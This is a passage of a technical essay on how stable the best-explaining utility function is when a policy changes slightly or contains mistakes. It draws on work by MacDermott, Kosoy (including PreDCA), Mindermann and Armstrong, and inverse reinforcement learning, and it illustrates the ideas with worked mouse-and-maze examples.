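# Instability of the best-explaining utility function under small policy changes and noise

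## What does it mean for a utility function to explain a policy best?

When a mouse nearly always walks to the cheese, most observers will say that it wants cheese. People ascribe goals to machines and to one another in the same way, mostly without a stated rule. Researchers who study agency have tried to supply one. In a common version, an observer writes each candidate goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible course of events. The observer scores each function by how well the system's behaviour serves it, subtracts a penalty for complexity, and picks the function with the highest score as the best explanation. A slight change in the behaviour, or a few mistakes, can abruptly change which function scores highest, and it is then unclear whether the system had a stable goal at all.

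The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may ascribe a goal to a system without looking inside it if the goal helps us predict what the system will do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a measurement. In its example, a mouse starts at the centre of a small grid, sees a piece of cheese to its left or right (each with probability one half), and walks towards it with probability 0.8. The hypothesis is that the mouse values getting the cheese at +1 and missing it at −1. Predicting its behaviour from this hypothesis also requires a rationality parameter, α, which measures how strongly the mouse favours better actions. With α at its best setting, the natural logarithm of 2, the hypothesis predicts exactly the 0.8 probability of walking towards the cheese. This prediction beats random guessing by 0.19 in natural-log units, or about 0.28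 bits, per step. For a mouse that always walks towards the cheese, the gain is one full bit.

So the mouse that gets the cheese four times in five is directed at cheese, but less so than a mouse that always gets it. This measures how much better than chance a single goal predicts the mouse's steps. Other goals might predict them as well or better, so we have to compare candidates to determine which goal the mouse has.

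### The terms of the contest

A slightly bigger mouse problem, with made-up numbers, will help define the terms. A maze has twenty junctions in a row. At each junction the mouse can turn left or right. Both turns lead to the next junction, but only one passes a piece of cheese. The cheese is on the right at twelve junctions and on the left at eight, in no pattern. The mouse can't smell the cheese, but it has learned the maze and collects all twenty pieces.

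A *policy* (π) is a rule that gives, for each history of observations and actions, the next action or a probability for each action. The maze mouse's policy is in effect a list of twenty turns. The grid mouse's policy is to move towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2.

A *utility function* (U) assigns a number to each possible course of events. One candidate for the maze mouse counts pieces of cheese, and another counts right turns. A third gives every course of events the same number, which describes a creature that doesn't care about anything.

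The *description length* of a utility function, K(U), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Suppose the cheese-counter takes 8 bits, the right-turn counter 5 and the constant function 1. (Real programs would be much longer.) These lengths depend on the programming language. Changing the language changes them by at most a constant, but Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that this constant can be arbitrarily large. One could design a language in which a favourite hypothesis has a one-character program.

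The *fit*, F(U, π), is a number in bits for how well the hypothesis that the policy pursues U accounts for the policy. The predictive gain that MacDermott and colleagues compute is one way of measuring fit. Another is *tail-probability fit*. Fix a prior over policies, ask how likely it is that a random policy from that prior does at least as well by U as π does, and take minus log2 of the answer:

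F(U, π) = −log2 Pr[ a random policy π′ does at least as well by U as π ]

Let the prior for the maze be a fair coin flip at every junction. There are then 2^20 = 1,048,576 equally likely lists of turns, and only one collects all the cheese. The probability of doing as well as the mouse is 1 in 2^20, so the cheese-counter has a fit of 20 bits. The right-turn counter has a fit of only 1.99 bits, because the mouse turns right twelve times out of twenty and a coin-flipper turns right at least that often with probability 0.252. The constant function has a fit of 0 because all policies score equally under it.

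The two ways of measuring fit don't always agree. MacDermott and colleagues note that, by their measure, a mouse that always walks away from the cheese is as goal-directed with respect to the cheese utility as one that always gets it, since both are equally far from chance. Its tail-probability fit is 0, because every policy does at least as well. The measures also differ on mice that sometimes miss. A mouse on the grid has four deterministic policies: always towards the cheese, always away, always left, and always right. Only the first does as well as a mouse that succeeds with probability 0.8, so if the prior gives each policy probability one quarter, that mouse's tail-probability fit is 2 bits, the same as the perfect mouse's. A prior with more policies, including ones that randomise, would give the two mice different fits.

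Neither measure of fit depends on the units of utility. Doubling all the numbers in a utility function, or adding ten to each, leaves both the goal it describes and its fit unchanged. Tail-probability fit depends only on the ranking of policies by expected utility.

### Why fit alone is empty

We can't just say that the mouse's goal is whatever utility function fits best, because any policy that doesn't randomise fits some utility function perfectly. For any such policy π, define a utility function U_π that equals 1 if every action is the one π specifies and 0 otherwise. Then π is optimal for U_π. This is true of a mouse that finds all the cheese, a mouse that blunders about, and a stone. If being optimal for some utility function were enough for having a goal, everything would have the goal of doing exactly what it does.

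With tail-probability fit the situation is in fact worse, since nothing can beat U_π. Whatever utility function we try, π itself is among the policies that do at least as well as π, so the tail probability can't be smaller than the prior probability of π. With U_π it is exactly that small, because no other policy earns the payment. Fit alone will therefore always put the contrived utility at the top, perhaps tied with others. (For a policy that randomises, the construction is weaker. Expected utility is an average over the actions in the mix, so the most one can do is to make all of them equally good, and then every other mixture of the same actions ties with π.)

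The proposed repair is to charge for complexity. The *score* of a candidate is its fit minus its description length, with a weight λ on simplicity:

S(U, π) = F(U, π) − λ K(U)

Here λ is 1 unless stated. The *best-explaining utility* is the candidate with the highest score, and the *margin* is its score minus that of the runner-up. A program for U_π has to contain the whole policy. The maze mouse's route has no pattern, so the program must spell out twenty turns at one bit each, plus a little code to compare them with what the mouse did. Say 24 bits in all. The contest then comes out like this:

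| Candidate utility | Fit (bits) | Description length (bits) | Score (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts pieces of cheese | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Constant | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Counts right turns | 1.99 | 5 | −3.01 |
| Pays only for this exact route (U_π) | 20 | 24 | −4 |

The cheese-counter utility explains the policy best, by 13 bits over the constant function. The contrived utility fits the policy as well as the cheese-counter does, but it ranks last because its description takes more bits than its improvement in fit saves.

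How well the repair works depends on the prior over policies. Under the coin-flip prior, a stone lying in the maze could count as more goal-directed than the mouse. If lying still is one of two options at each of twenty moments, only one sequence in 2^20 consists entirely of lying still, so a utility function that rewards lying still has a fit of 20 bits. This utility function is also very simple. If its complexity were 5 bits, it would score 20 − 5 = 15, more than the mouse's utility function.

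The natural solution is a prior that favours simple policies, one that gives π a probability of at least 2^(−K(π)), where K(π) is the length of the shortest program for the policy. The tail probability is at least the probability of π, so the fit is at most K(π), and the score of any candidate U is at most K(π) − K(U). The stone's policy takes only a few bits to describe, so no goal can score more than a few bits for it. The contrived utility function is about as long as the policy it copies, so its score can't be much above zero for any policy. Only policies that are long to describe and serve a goal that is short to describe can score high. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, an essay on the same problem, proposes a closely related quantity, the complexity of an agent's behaviour minus the complexity of the simplest utility function that corresponds to it. The essay suggests that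 there may be no utility function that expresses human decisions in substantially fewer bits than a catalogue of evolved habits would.

A well-known objection to relying on simplicity in this way, made by Mindermann and Armstrong, is that it can't separate preferences from irrationality. Behaviour depends on both a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. They argue that the simplest pairs compatible with a given policy include degenerate ones, such as a planner that ignores the reward. They also argue that any sensible pair has a counterpart of about the same complexity in which both the reward and the planner are reversed, so a mouse that wants cheese and is good at getting it could also be described as one that hates cheese and is terrible at avoiding it. The score avoids this problem by restricting the planner. A policy fits U only if it does well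 by U, so the explanation that the mouse hates cheese has a fit of 0. This restriction is an assumption about how goals relate to behaviour, which observing the mouse can't establish, and Mindermann and Armstrong argue that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

### Kosoy's definition of goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, disagrees with them about how much we can infer from behaviour. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she acknowledges that any policy is optimal for the utility function that rewards exactly that policy, but argues that we can still infer a utility function from behaviour if the behaviour is agentic enough. The idea comes from her earlier definition of goal-directed intelligence.

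The definition has one more ingredient than the score does, a prior ζ over environments, which stands for the agent's beliefs about the world it acts in. She needs it because there is a second way to cheat. Instead of rigging the utility function, one can rig the beliefs: if the mouse is certain that any departure from its route leads to disaster, then its route is optimal for almost any goal. So beliefs must be charged for as well. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ such that the following holds for every policy π′:

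if π′ does at least as well as π by U under ζ, then K(π′) ≥ g + K(U) + K(ζ)

The definition requires every policy that does as well as π to take at least g more bits to describe than the goal and the beliefs together. For the beliefs' term, K(ζ), Kosoy uses the divergence of ζ from the Solomonoff prior, a standard prior that includes every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simpler ones. K(ζ) is therefore small for beliefs close to this prior and large for beliefs that already contain a lot of specific information. The contrived utility U_π gains nothing under this definition. Since π does as well as itself, K(π) must be at least g + K(U_π), but U_π takes about as many bits to describe as π, so g can't be much above zero.

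Perhaps surprisingly, the definition gives the maze mouse almost no goal-directedness. The mouse's route is optimal for cheese only under beliefs that include the layout of the maze, and those beliefs take about twenty bits to describe. Anyone who has the layout and the goal can work out the route, so its description can't be much longer than theirs combined. Kosoy saw that this would happen quite generally, because the phrase "the optimal policy for U under ζ" is itself a description of the policy and is hardly longer than K(U) + K(ζ). Her first response was to count computing time and memory as well as program length, so that a policy can count as complex because the planning behind it takes a lot of computation. She later noticed that the definition also makes sense without counting time and memory. The Solomonoff prior consists of computable hypotheses but is not computable itself, and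 the optimal policy under such a prior need not have any program. When no computable policy does as well as π, g is infinite, and she calls π perfectly goal-directed.

This makes the definition demanding, because it gives little credit to an agent that has memorized a single world rather than learned its way around many possible ones. The score above has no penalty for beliefs and treats the environment as known, so the maze mouse does well on it.

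*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* contains a similar, later measure. Kosoy describes it as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency, and her candidates for the policy's utility function are the ones that attain the maximum or come close to it. If several quite different utility functions come close, the policy has several candidate goals, and there is no obvious way to choose among them. Kosoy doesn't expect a unique answer for everything. She says there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock, for example, though she once conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined utilities.

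### The PreDCA formula, and the score inside it

Kosoy's definition asks how long the shortest policy is that does as well as π. One can ask instead how probable it is that a random policy does as well, and she takes this route in PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. It is a proposal for an AI that works out which agent brought it into existence, infers that agent's utility function and acts on it. According to *PreDCA*, a write-up of her talk on the proposal, the probability that an agent with policy π has utility function U is

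Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[ a random policy does at least as well by U as π ]

A utility function is therefore probable if it is simple and few policies score as well on it as the one being explained. The numerator guards against explanations such as "a table is superb at being exactly the table it is." That utility function would need a complete description of the table, so its K(U) would be enormous and its probability negligible.

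This formula and the score are the same thing in different notation. Write T for the tail probability in the denominator and Z for the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

log2 Pr[U] = −log2 T − K(U) − log2 Z

The term −log2 T is the tail-probability fit, F(U, π), so the right-hand side is F(U, π) − K(U) − log2 Z. This is the score with λ = 1, minus a constant that is the same for every candidate. The candidate with the highest score is therefore also the most probable one, so the point estimate is the mode of the posterior.

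The *posterior over utilities* converts scores into probabilities, giving each candidate U a probability proportional to 2^(βS(U, π)). The *inverse temperature* β controls how sharply the distribution concentrates on high scores. At β = 1 and λ = 1, this is the PreDCA formula. For the maze mouse, it gives the cheese-counter a probability of 99.98 per cent, and the 13-bit margin over the constant function becomes odds of 2^13, or 8,192, to 1. At β = 0.1, the same four scores give the cheese-counter a probability of only 48 per cent. As β grows without limit, all the probability moves to the top candidate and the posterior becomes the point estimate.

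The term "posterior" is slightly loose here. The formula resembles Bayes' rule, with 2^(−K(U)) as the prior and 1/T in place of the likelihood, but a real likelihood would sum to one over the possible policies for each U, and 1/T doesn't. In the maze, the sum of 1/T over all 1,048,576 routes, weighted by the coin-flip prior, is 1 for the constant function but could be as high as 14.4 for a utility function that ranks every route differently. Correcting for this would change the candidates' relative scores by at most 3.9 bits, which wouldn't affect the result when the margin is 13 bits but could matter when the margin is small. Other researchers have applied Bayes' rule to a proper model of behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues cite 2018 work by Orseau and colleagues, which puts a simplicity prior on utility functions, assumes an agent that acts at random some fixed fraction of the time, and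 computes the probability that a system is an agent and not "just a device".

Choosing the highest-scoring candidate and keeping the whole distribution are two ways of using the same list of scores, which matters for stability. *PreDCA* does both. Its formula assigns a probability to every utility function, but when the AI has to decide which program is its user, it picks the one with the largest value of fit minus description length.

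### Two ways for behaviour to change

Changing the policy changes the scores of the candidate utility functions and may also change their ranking.

One kind of small policy change is a shift in action probabilities, which can be arbitrarily small. The mouse on the grid walks towards the cheese with probability 0.8 when rested and 0.79 after a poor night's sleep. The tired mouse may still take the same steps the rested mouse would have taken, and an observer would need thousands of steps to notice the shift. On the predictive measure, it lowers the fit of the cheese utility from 0.278 to 0.259 bits per step.

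The other kind of change is a few wrong actions. Suppose the maze mouse turns away from the cheese at the seventh junction and acts as before at the other nineteen. That turn is a *noisy action*, meaning an action that departs from what the system's supposed goal recommends. The definition says "supposed" because the mouse's goal might actually be cheese everywhere except at the seventh junction, in which case the turn isn't a mistake. If the policy doesn't randomise, this kind of change can't be arbitrarily small, because the smallest possible change is a different action at one junction.

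## Why must the best explanation change abruptly somewhere?

When a mouse's action probabilities shift gradually, the scores of the candidate goals usually shift gradually too. But the highest-scoring goal can only change abruptly, when one goal overtakes another. In an example that again uses made-up numbers, a mouse makes 20 visits, each time going to the cheese with probability p and otherwise to the water. The observer considers only two goals, "wants cheese" and "wants water".

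Both hypotheses allow for 10 per cent errors. A mouse that wants cheese goes to the cheese with probability 0.9, and a mouse that wants water goes there with probability 0.1. Each visit to the cheese therefore favours "wants cheese" by a factor of nine, or log2 9 = 3.17 bits, and each visit to the water favours "wants water" by the same amount. Suppose "wants cheese" takes 8 bits to describe and "wants water" takes 10. If we measure fit as the expected gain over predicting coin flips, the scores differ by

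S(cheese) − S(water) = 2 + 20 × 3.17 × (2p − 1)

The 2 is the advantage in simplicity, and 2p − 1 is how much more often the mouse goes to the cheese than to the water. The difference is zero when 2p − 1 = −2/63.4, which gives p = 0.484.

| Probability of cheese (p) | Score of "wants cheese" | Score of "wants water" | Winner | Margin (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.62 | −50.10 | cheese | 52.72 |
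| 0.50 | −22.74 | −24.74 | cheese | 2.00 |
| 0.49 | −23.37 | −24.11 | cheese | 0.73 |
| 0.48 | −24.01 | −23.47 | water | 0.54 |
| 0.10 | −48.10 | 0.62 | water | 48.72 |

The ascribed goal stays the same as p falls from 0.90 to 0.49, even though the behaviour changes a great deal. It then switches completely between 0.49 and 0.48. Mice with those two values of p differ on only about one visit in a hundred, and an observer would need roughly 27,000 visits to tell them apart with 95 per cent reliability.

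The same pattern appears when we go from goals to behaviour. In an example from *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024), an agent on a line receives a reward of c times its position x. It should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative. A small change in c therefore makes no difference to the best behaviour unless c is close to zero.

A mouse with p near 0.484 is practically tossing a coin, so one might object that it makes no sense to say it wants cheese or wants water. Both goals also score much worse on this mouse than coin flips do. We can therefore bring back the constant function ("doesn't care") as a third candidate. It predicts coin flips, so its score is −1 for every p. "Wants cheese" now wins only above p = 0.843, and "wants water" only below 0.126. These answers are more sensible, but the best explanation now changes abruptly at two values of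 p instead of one.

### How large a margin keeps the winner in place

Most small policy changes leave the best explanation the same, and a simple lemma gives a sufficient condition for this. Suppose that goal A scores highest under policy π by a margin m, and that changing the policy to π′ changes no candidate's score by more than δ. If m > 2δ, A still scores highest.

For any rival B, A's score falls by at most δ and B's rises by at most δ, so A's lead over B is still at least m − 2δ, which is positive.

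When cheese is compared with water, changing p by some amount moves each score by 63.4 times that amount. At p = 0.9, cheese leads by 52.7 bits, so by the lemma it keeps winning as long as p changes by less than 0.416. A decrease of that size brings p to 0.484, which is exactly where the switch happens, because the two scores move by equal amounts in opposite directions.

The lemma often underestimates how far the policy can change before the best explanation does. With the constant function included, the margin at p = 0.9 is only 3.62 bits, so the lemma guarantees that cheese remains the best explanation only down to p = 0.871. Cheese in fact remains the best down to p = 0.843, because the constant function's score doesn't change.

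At a tie the margin is zero, so the lemma doesn't guarantee that the winner stays the same. When p is exactly at the crossing point, an arbitrarily small increase makes cheese the sole winner, and an equally small decrease makes water the sole winner. Whichever goal the observer picked at the tie, an arbitrarily small change in p can replace it with the other.

Although there are infinitely many utility functions, the complexity penalty leaves only finitely many that can win, so the winner doesn't always have others scoring just below it. Predictive fit can't exceed one bit per visit, or 20 bits in all, so a utility function that takes 22 bits or more to describe scores at most −2, which is less than the constant function's −1. Only shorter programs can win, and there are fewer than 2^22 of those, about four million.

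### Why a cleverer rule doesn't help

The score is one rule for getting from a policy to a goal. Any such rule must change its answer abruptly somewhere if it always returns a single utility function with a finite description and doesn't return the same one for every policy.

The argument uses two facts. First, stochastic policies form a *connected* space, meaning it isn't split into separate pieces. We can move continuously from any policy to any other by mixing their action probabilities and gradually shifting the weight from the old policy to the new one. Second, utility functions with finite descriptions are *countable*, because each has a program that is a finite string of symbols, and we can list all such strings.

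If a rule returns goal A for one policy and a different goal B for another, its answer must jump somewhere as the first policy changes continuously into the second. Under any measure of distance between goals, the distance from A to the rule's current answer starts at zero and ends at some positive number D. If the answer never jumped, this distance would take every value between 0 and D. Each of these uncountably many values requires a different goal, but only countably many goals are available. More generally, a continuous map from a connected space into a countable metric space is constant.

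A closely related result in computer science concerns programs that make yes-or-no decisions about real numbers. Sherman, Chlipala and colleagues (2018) explain in *Computable decision making on the reals and other spaces* that if such a program computes exactly with real numbers, answers for every input, and always gives the same answer for the same input, it must answer yes to all inputs or no to all inputs.

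The argument doesn't require the jump to be large. A rule could return a blend, with weight w on cheese and 1 − w on water, where w follows p. If w can be any real number, the rule is continuous, but most of these blends have no finite description because most real numbers have none. If the rule rounds w to three decimals, every blend has a finite description and w jumps by 0.001 at a time. The argument therefore leaves open how far apart the goals on either side of a jump can be. The complexity penalty does favour bigger steps, since each further decimal of w adds about 3.3 bits to the description.

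Allowing every real number doesn't always help either. In a standard model of noisy choice, the inferred strength of a mouse's preference for cheese depends on the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which passes smoothly through zero as p passes 0.5. But the goal, as before, doesn't depend on the units of utility. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if all that can matter to the mouse is whether it gets the cheese, there are effectively just three utility functions: one that favours getting it, one that favours missing it and one that is indifferent. So as p passes 0.5, the goal switches to its opposite even though the inferred strength changes smoothly.

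Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, have studied this problem in general. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), small changes in the observed policy lead to small errors in the inferred reward only if rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. This condition fails for a mouse that faintly prefers cheese and one that faintly prefers water, because their goals are opposite but they behave almost alike. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that very mild errors in the assumed link between rewards and behaviour can also produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

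To avoid the jump, we have to give up one of the argument's assumptions. Sherman and colleagues identify two ways a program can do this. It may give no answer on some inputs. For example, a program that compares a number with zero may never return an answer if the number is exactly zero. Or it may tolerate a small error, so that either answer is acceptable for numbers close to zero. For the mouse, the observer would either decline to name a goal at p = 0.484 or accept either goal for values of p close to it.

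Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, turn the band into an explicit rule. A standard classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Their rule returns a set of classes when the scores are close. A class belongs to the set if moving the list of scores by less than a chosen distance ε can put that class ahead of every other class by at least ε/√2. With two candidates, the rule returns both whenever the margin between their scores is below ε/√2.

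If we set that threshold at one bit, the observer of the mouse names both goals when p is between 0.476 and 0.492. The set still changes abruptly at each end of this band. As p falls, the answer goes from cheese, to cheese or water, to water. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) describes the set as unchanged by small perturbations, which is true near the old boundary but not at the ends of the band. Soloff and colleagues give a weaker but still useful guarantee that two lists of scores less than ε apart always yield sets with at least one member in common, so a small change in the scores never produces an answer that completely contradicts the old one.

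Randomness helps less than one might expect. *On the Glitch Phenomenon* (2017) concerns physical devices that select one of finitely many outcomes based on a continuous input, such as a circuit that determines which of two pulses came first. If the device behaves continuously, it takes arbitrarily long to reach an outcome on some inputs. Adding noise only makes it impossible to predict which inputs these are. Similarly, the closer p is to 0.484, the more visits an observer must count to tell which side of 0.484 it is on.

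### Policies that don't randomise

The argument about connected spaces fails for deterministic policies. With 20 visits, as in the maze, they can't change by less than one action. Even with infinitely long histories, they don't form a connected space, because any two different policies prescribe different actions at some history, and that difference splits the space into separate pieces with no path between them. So a rule can be continuous without being constant. For example, we could say that a mouse wants cheese if its first visit is to the cheese, and water otherwise. This rule is continuous but poor, because it ignores everything the mouse does later.

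For these policies it makes more sense to count changed actions. Take two lists of 20 visits to which a rule assigns different goals, and turn one into the other by changing one visit at a time. The goal has to change at some step, so there are two lists that differ in a single visit and receive different goals. (Between infinitely long lists, this works only if they differ in finitely many places.)

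In the cheese and water example, the best explanation changes when the number of visits to the cheese drops from ten to nine. At ten, "wants cheese" leads by 2 bits because it is simpler. Replacing one cheese visit with a water visit moves the difference by 6.34 bits, so at nine "wants water" leads by 4.34 bits, and the two are never tied. One visit is 5 per cent of this mouse's behaviour, but a single changed visit can still change the best explanation in a history of a million visits, where it is a negligible part of the behaviour.

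### What does change continuously

If there are finitely many candidates and their scores vary continuously with the policy, the top score also varies continuously, even where the winner changes. If no candidate's score moves by more than δ, the top score can't move by more than δ either, because the old winner still has at least the old top score minus δ and no candidate can have more than the old top score plus δ. Unlike the margin lemma, this holds even at a tie. When p decreases from 0.49 to 0.48, the top score falls from −23.37 to −23.74 at the crossing, then rises to −23.47. The net change is only 0.1 bits, although a different goal now has the top score.

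The degree to which a system is goal-directed can therefore be stable even when the goal that best explains it is not. MacDermott and colleagues draw this distinction between inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to identify the goal a system is optimising, and their own work, which measures to what extent the system can be seen as optimising a goal. When they don't know the utility function, they take the highest goal-directedness over a class of candidates, so their measure is a top score with no penalty for description length. An observer who can't decide whether the mouse is after cheese or water can still report how well the better of the two goals explains its behaviour.

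They also warn that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different goal-directedness scores, for instance if they take different actions in the starting state and so spend their time in different places. This seems to conflict with the previous point, but replacing one action with another moves the first action's probability from 1 to 0, which is a large change even if it affects a single state. If the system shifted that probability gradually, its score would change gradually too. The change could still be steep, so a continuous measure of goal-directedness can be sensitive in practice.

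The scores also have to be continuous, and tail-probability fit isn't always continuous. The grid mouse, with its four equally likely policies, has a fit of 2 bits as long as it succeeds more than half the time. At exactly one half, always going left and always going right do as well as the mouse, and the fit drops to 0.42 bits. The degree of goal-directedness then jumps too. A prior that favours simple policies has the same problem, because it also gives individual policies a positive probability. A prior that gives no positive probability to any single level of performance avoids these jumps, but the fit then grows without limit as the policy approaches the optimum.

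The maximum theorem, which the mathematician Claude Berge proved in 1959, underlies the contrast between the top score and the winner. For a finite list of goals with continuous scores, it implies that the top score is continuous and that the set of winners, which contains every goal tied for the top, is *upper hemicontinuous*. This means that if a goal wins under policies arbitrarily close to π, it also wins, or at least ties, under π itself. That holds because, by the margin lemma, a goal that trails under π trails by a definite amount, which a small enough change in the policy can't make up.

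The set of winners need not be *lower hemicontinuous*. That property would require every goal that wins or ties under π to have a winner close to it under all policies close to π. At p = 0.484, cheese and water tie, so the set contains both. At any higher p it contains only cheese, which isn't close to water. So a small move away from a tie can abruptly remove goals from the set, but it can't add any that weren't already tied there.

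Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, applies the theorem to the opposite question, how the best policy depends on the reward, to explain why language models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes change their behaviour suddenly. If the reward changes by at most r, the value of acting optimally changes by at most r/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight on rewards one step later. The set of optimal actions can still shrink abruptly, and any rule that picks a single optimal action is discontinuous at a tie. Xu shows that even a policy that chooses equally among m tied actions is discontinuous, because an arbitrarily small change in the reward can shift a fraction (m − 1)/m of the probability, which is at least one half. An observer who splits the verdict equally between tied goals would have the same problem, since they would give each of the mouse's two goals half the weight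 at p = 0.484 and give cheese all of it just above that.

An observer can still work out in advance which goals might become the best explanation after a policy change. If the change moves no score by more than δ, only goals within 2δ of the current top score can have the top score afterwards. For a mouse at p = 0.9 and a change that moves scores by up to 2 bits, the cutoff is 4 bits. "Doesn't care" is 3.62 bits behind, so it could become the best explanation, but "wants water" is far more than 4 bits behind and could not.

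## How much do a few noisy actions lower the score of a goal?

A mistake doesn't change a goal's description length, so it can lower the goal's score only by lowering its fit. Depending on how fit is measured, the same mistake may remove none of that fit, a few bits of it, or all of it.

We can compare the measures on a larger maze, again with made-up numbers. It has 100 junctions with two turns each. At each junction, one turn passes a piece of cheese, and which turn that is follows no pattern. A mouse that makes k mistakes collects 100 − k pieces. We are testing the goal whose utility is the number of pieces collected.

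Under the strictest measure, a mouse with a goal always takes the best action. "Wants cheese" then gives probability 1 to the perfect list of turns and 0 to every other list. One wrong turn makes the likelihood zero and its logarithm minus infinity, and later correct turns can't raise it. The only goals left are those for which the turn wasn't a mistake, such as the constant function, under which every action is optimal. A usable measure therefore has to allow for mistakes.

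### Counting the policies that do as well

Tail-probability fit leaves room for mistakes by asking how many policies do at least as well as the mouse. With a fair coin flip at every junction as the prior, there are 2^100 equally likely lists of turns. If the mouse makes k mistakes, the lists that do at least as well are those with k mistakes or fewer, so

F = 100 − log2 [ C(100, 0) + C(100, 1) + … + C(100, k) ]

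where C(100, j) is the number of ways to choose which j junctions to get wrong. With no mistakes the sum is 1 and the fit is 100 bits. With one mistake the sum is 1 + 100 = 101, whose logarithm is 6.7, so the fit is 93.3 bits. With five it is

1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 + 3,921,225 + 75,287,520 = 79,375,496

and the fit is 100 − 26.2 = 73.8 bits.

The first mistake lowers the score by 6.7 bits and the fifth by only 4.3. The total loss is roughly the number of bits needed to specify which junctions the mouse got wrong. In a long history with a steady error rate, mistakes remove about 8 per cent of the fit if the mouse errs once in a hundred choices, 29 per cent if once in twenty, and 47 per cent if once in ten.

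The cheese goal can still score highest after many mistakes if the only alternative is a constant utility function. Suppose again that the cheese-counter takes 8 bits to describe and the constant function takes 1. With 37 mistakes, the cheese-counter has a fit of 7.4 bits and a score of −0.6, which is still higher than the constant function's −1. With 38 mistakes, its score falls below −1.

So far, every piece of cheese has counted equally. Suppose instead that the goal is to collect the complete set, with utility 1 for all 100 pieces and 0 for anything less. A perfect mouse has a fit of 100 bits for this goal too. After one mistake its utility is 0, so every policy does at least as well and the fit is 0. With the same prior and behaviour as before, the mistake now lowers the fit by 100 bits instead of 6.7.

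By the margin lemma, the winner keeps its place if its margin is more than twice the largest change in any score. If all the candidates count successes at separate junctions, one changed turn moves each score by at most 6.7 bits, so any margin above 13.4 bits is enough. If one of them is an all-or-nothing goal, a changed turn can move its score by 100 bits. The lemma would then require a margin of more than 200 bits, but no candidate can have a fit above 100.

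### A prior that favours simple policies

The coin-flip prior has the drawback that it can make a stone look more goal-directed than a mouse, which is why a prior that favours simple policies seemed better. Under such a prior, each extra bit in a policy's description roughly halves its probability. The tail probability therefore comes mostly from the simplest policies that do well enough, and the fit is roughly the length of the shortest one:

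F(U, π) ≈ the smallest K(π′) among policies π′ that do at least as well by U as π

If the mouse's performance slowly gets worse, the fit stays the same until some simpler policy does as well as the mouse. The fit then drops at once to the length of that policy. So the fit is a step function of the utility the mouse achieves, and the steps can be very large. Kosoy's definition of goal-directed intelligence has the same feature, because it also looks for the shortest policy that does as well as the agent.

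In an extreme case with made-up numbers, a mouse faces 1,000 choices. At 996 of them it can turn one of two ways, and a rule that takes 50 bits to describe always finds the cheese. The other four are locked boxes with cheese inside, and the same random 950-bit code opens all of them. Perfect play requires both the rule and the code, which together take 1,000 bits. A policy with three or fewer mistakes must open at least one box, so it still needs the whole code and takes about 1,000 bits. The mouse's first three mistakes therefore don't lower the fit. After the fourth, the 50-bit rule does as well as the mouse, and the fit falls by 950 bits.

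This example depends on the long code. If all 1,000 choices had only two options, we could describe perfect play by giving the 50-bit rule and listing its four exceptions. There are about 41.4 billion ways to choose four junctions out of 1,000, so the list takes 35.3 bits, and perfect play takes about 85 bits plus some overhead. The four mistakes could then lower the fit by hardly more than 35 bits. By the same argument, k mistakes in n two-way choices can't lower this fit by much more than log2 C(n, k) bits, which is close to the drop they cause under the coin-flip prior. A few mistakes can lower it by hundreds of bits only if the choices are very hard to get right by luck.

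### When a mistake costs what it loses

Tail-probability fit uses only the mouse's total performance. Another family of measures uses the probability of each action if the mouse has the goal. In the *Boltzmann-rational* model, an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(αQ), where Q is the value it can expect after that action and α is the rationality parameter. The best action is therefore e^(α × value lost) times as probable as a mistaken one, where the value lost is the difference between their Q values. Choosing the mistaken action instead of the best one lowers the log-probability by α times the value lost in natural-log units, or 1.44 times that in bits.

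The grid mouse that gets the cheese four times in five has α = ln 2, so each unit of value it loses lowers the goal's score by one bit. A miss reduces the value from +1 to −1 and so lowers the score by 2 bits, which agrees with log2(0.8/0.2).

A small mistake therefore lowers a goal's score only slightly, but there is no limit to how much a serious one can lower it. Suppose that at one of the 100 junctions the wrong turn leads to a cat, which is 500 units worse than the right turn. The mouse gets the other 99 junctions right and then walks into the cat. Relative to coin-flipping, the 99 right turns add about 67 bits to the score of "wants cheese and fears cats", and the wrong turn subtracts 499. The fit is −432 bits, so this hypothesis explains the mouse's behavior far worse than coin-flipping does.

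The observer could lower α to allow for a less careful mouse. But the best α is above zero only if the mouse achieves more total utility than a coin-flipper would, and this mouse does 99 units better on cheese and 250 units worse on cats. If α can't be negative, its best value is 0, at which the hypothesis predicts coin flips and the 99 pieces of cheese add nothing to the fit. Tail-probability fit, with the coin-flip prior, gives nearly the same result. Half of all policies avoid the cat and so do better than the mouse, which leaves a fit of 1 bit. One difference is that tail-probability fit can't fall below zero.

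### When every mistake is a slip

An *ε-greedy* agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and a wrong one with probability ε, whatever the consequences. With two options, a mistake lowers the goal's score by log2((1 − ε)/ε) bits compared with the best action. At ε = 0.1 the difference is 3.17 bits, whether the agent walks into a cat or misses a piece of cheese.

The observer usually doesn't know ε. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, get rid of it by averaging over all values from 0 to 1 with equal weight. For k mistakes in n two-way choices, each with a single best action, the average likelihood is

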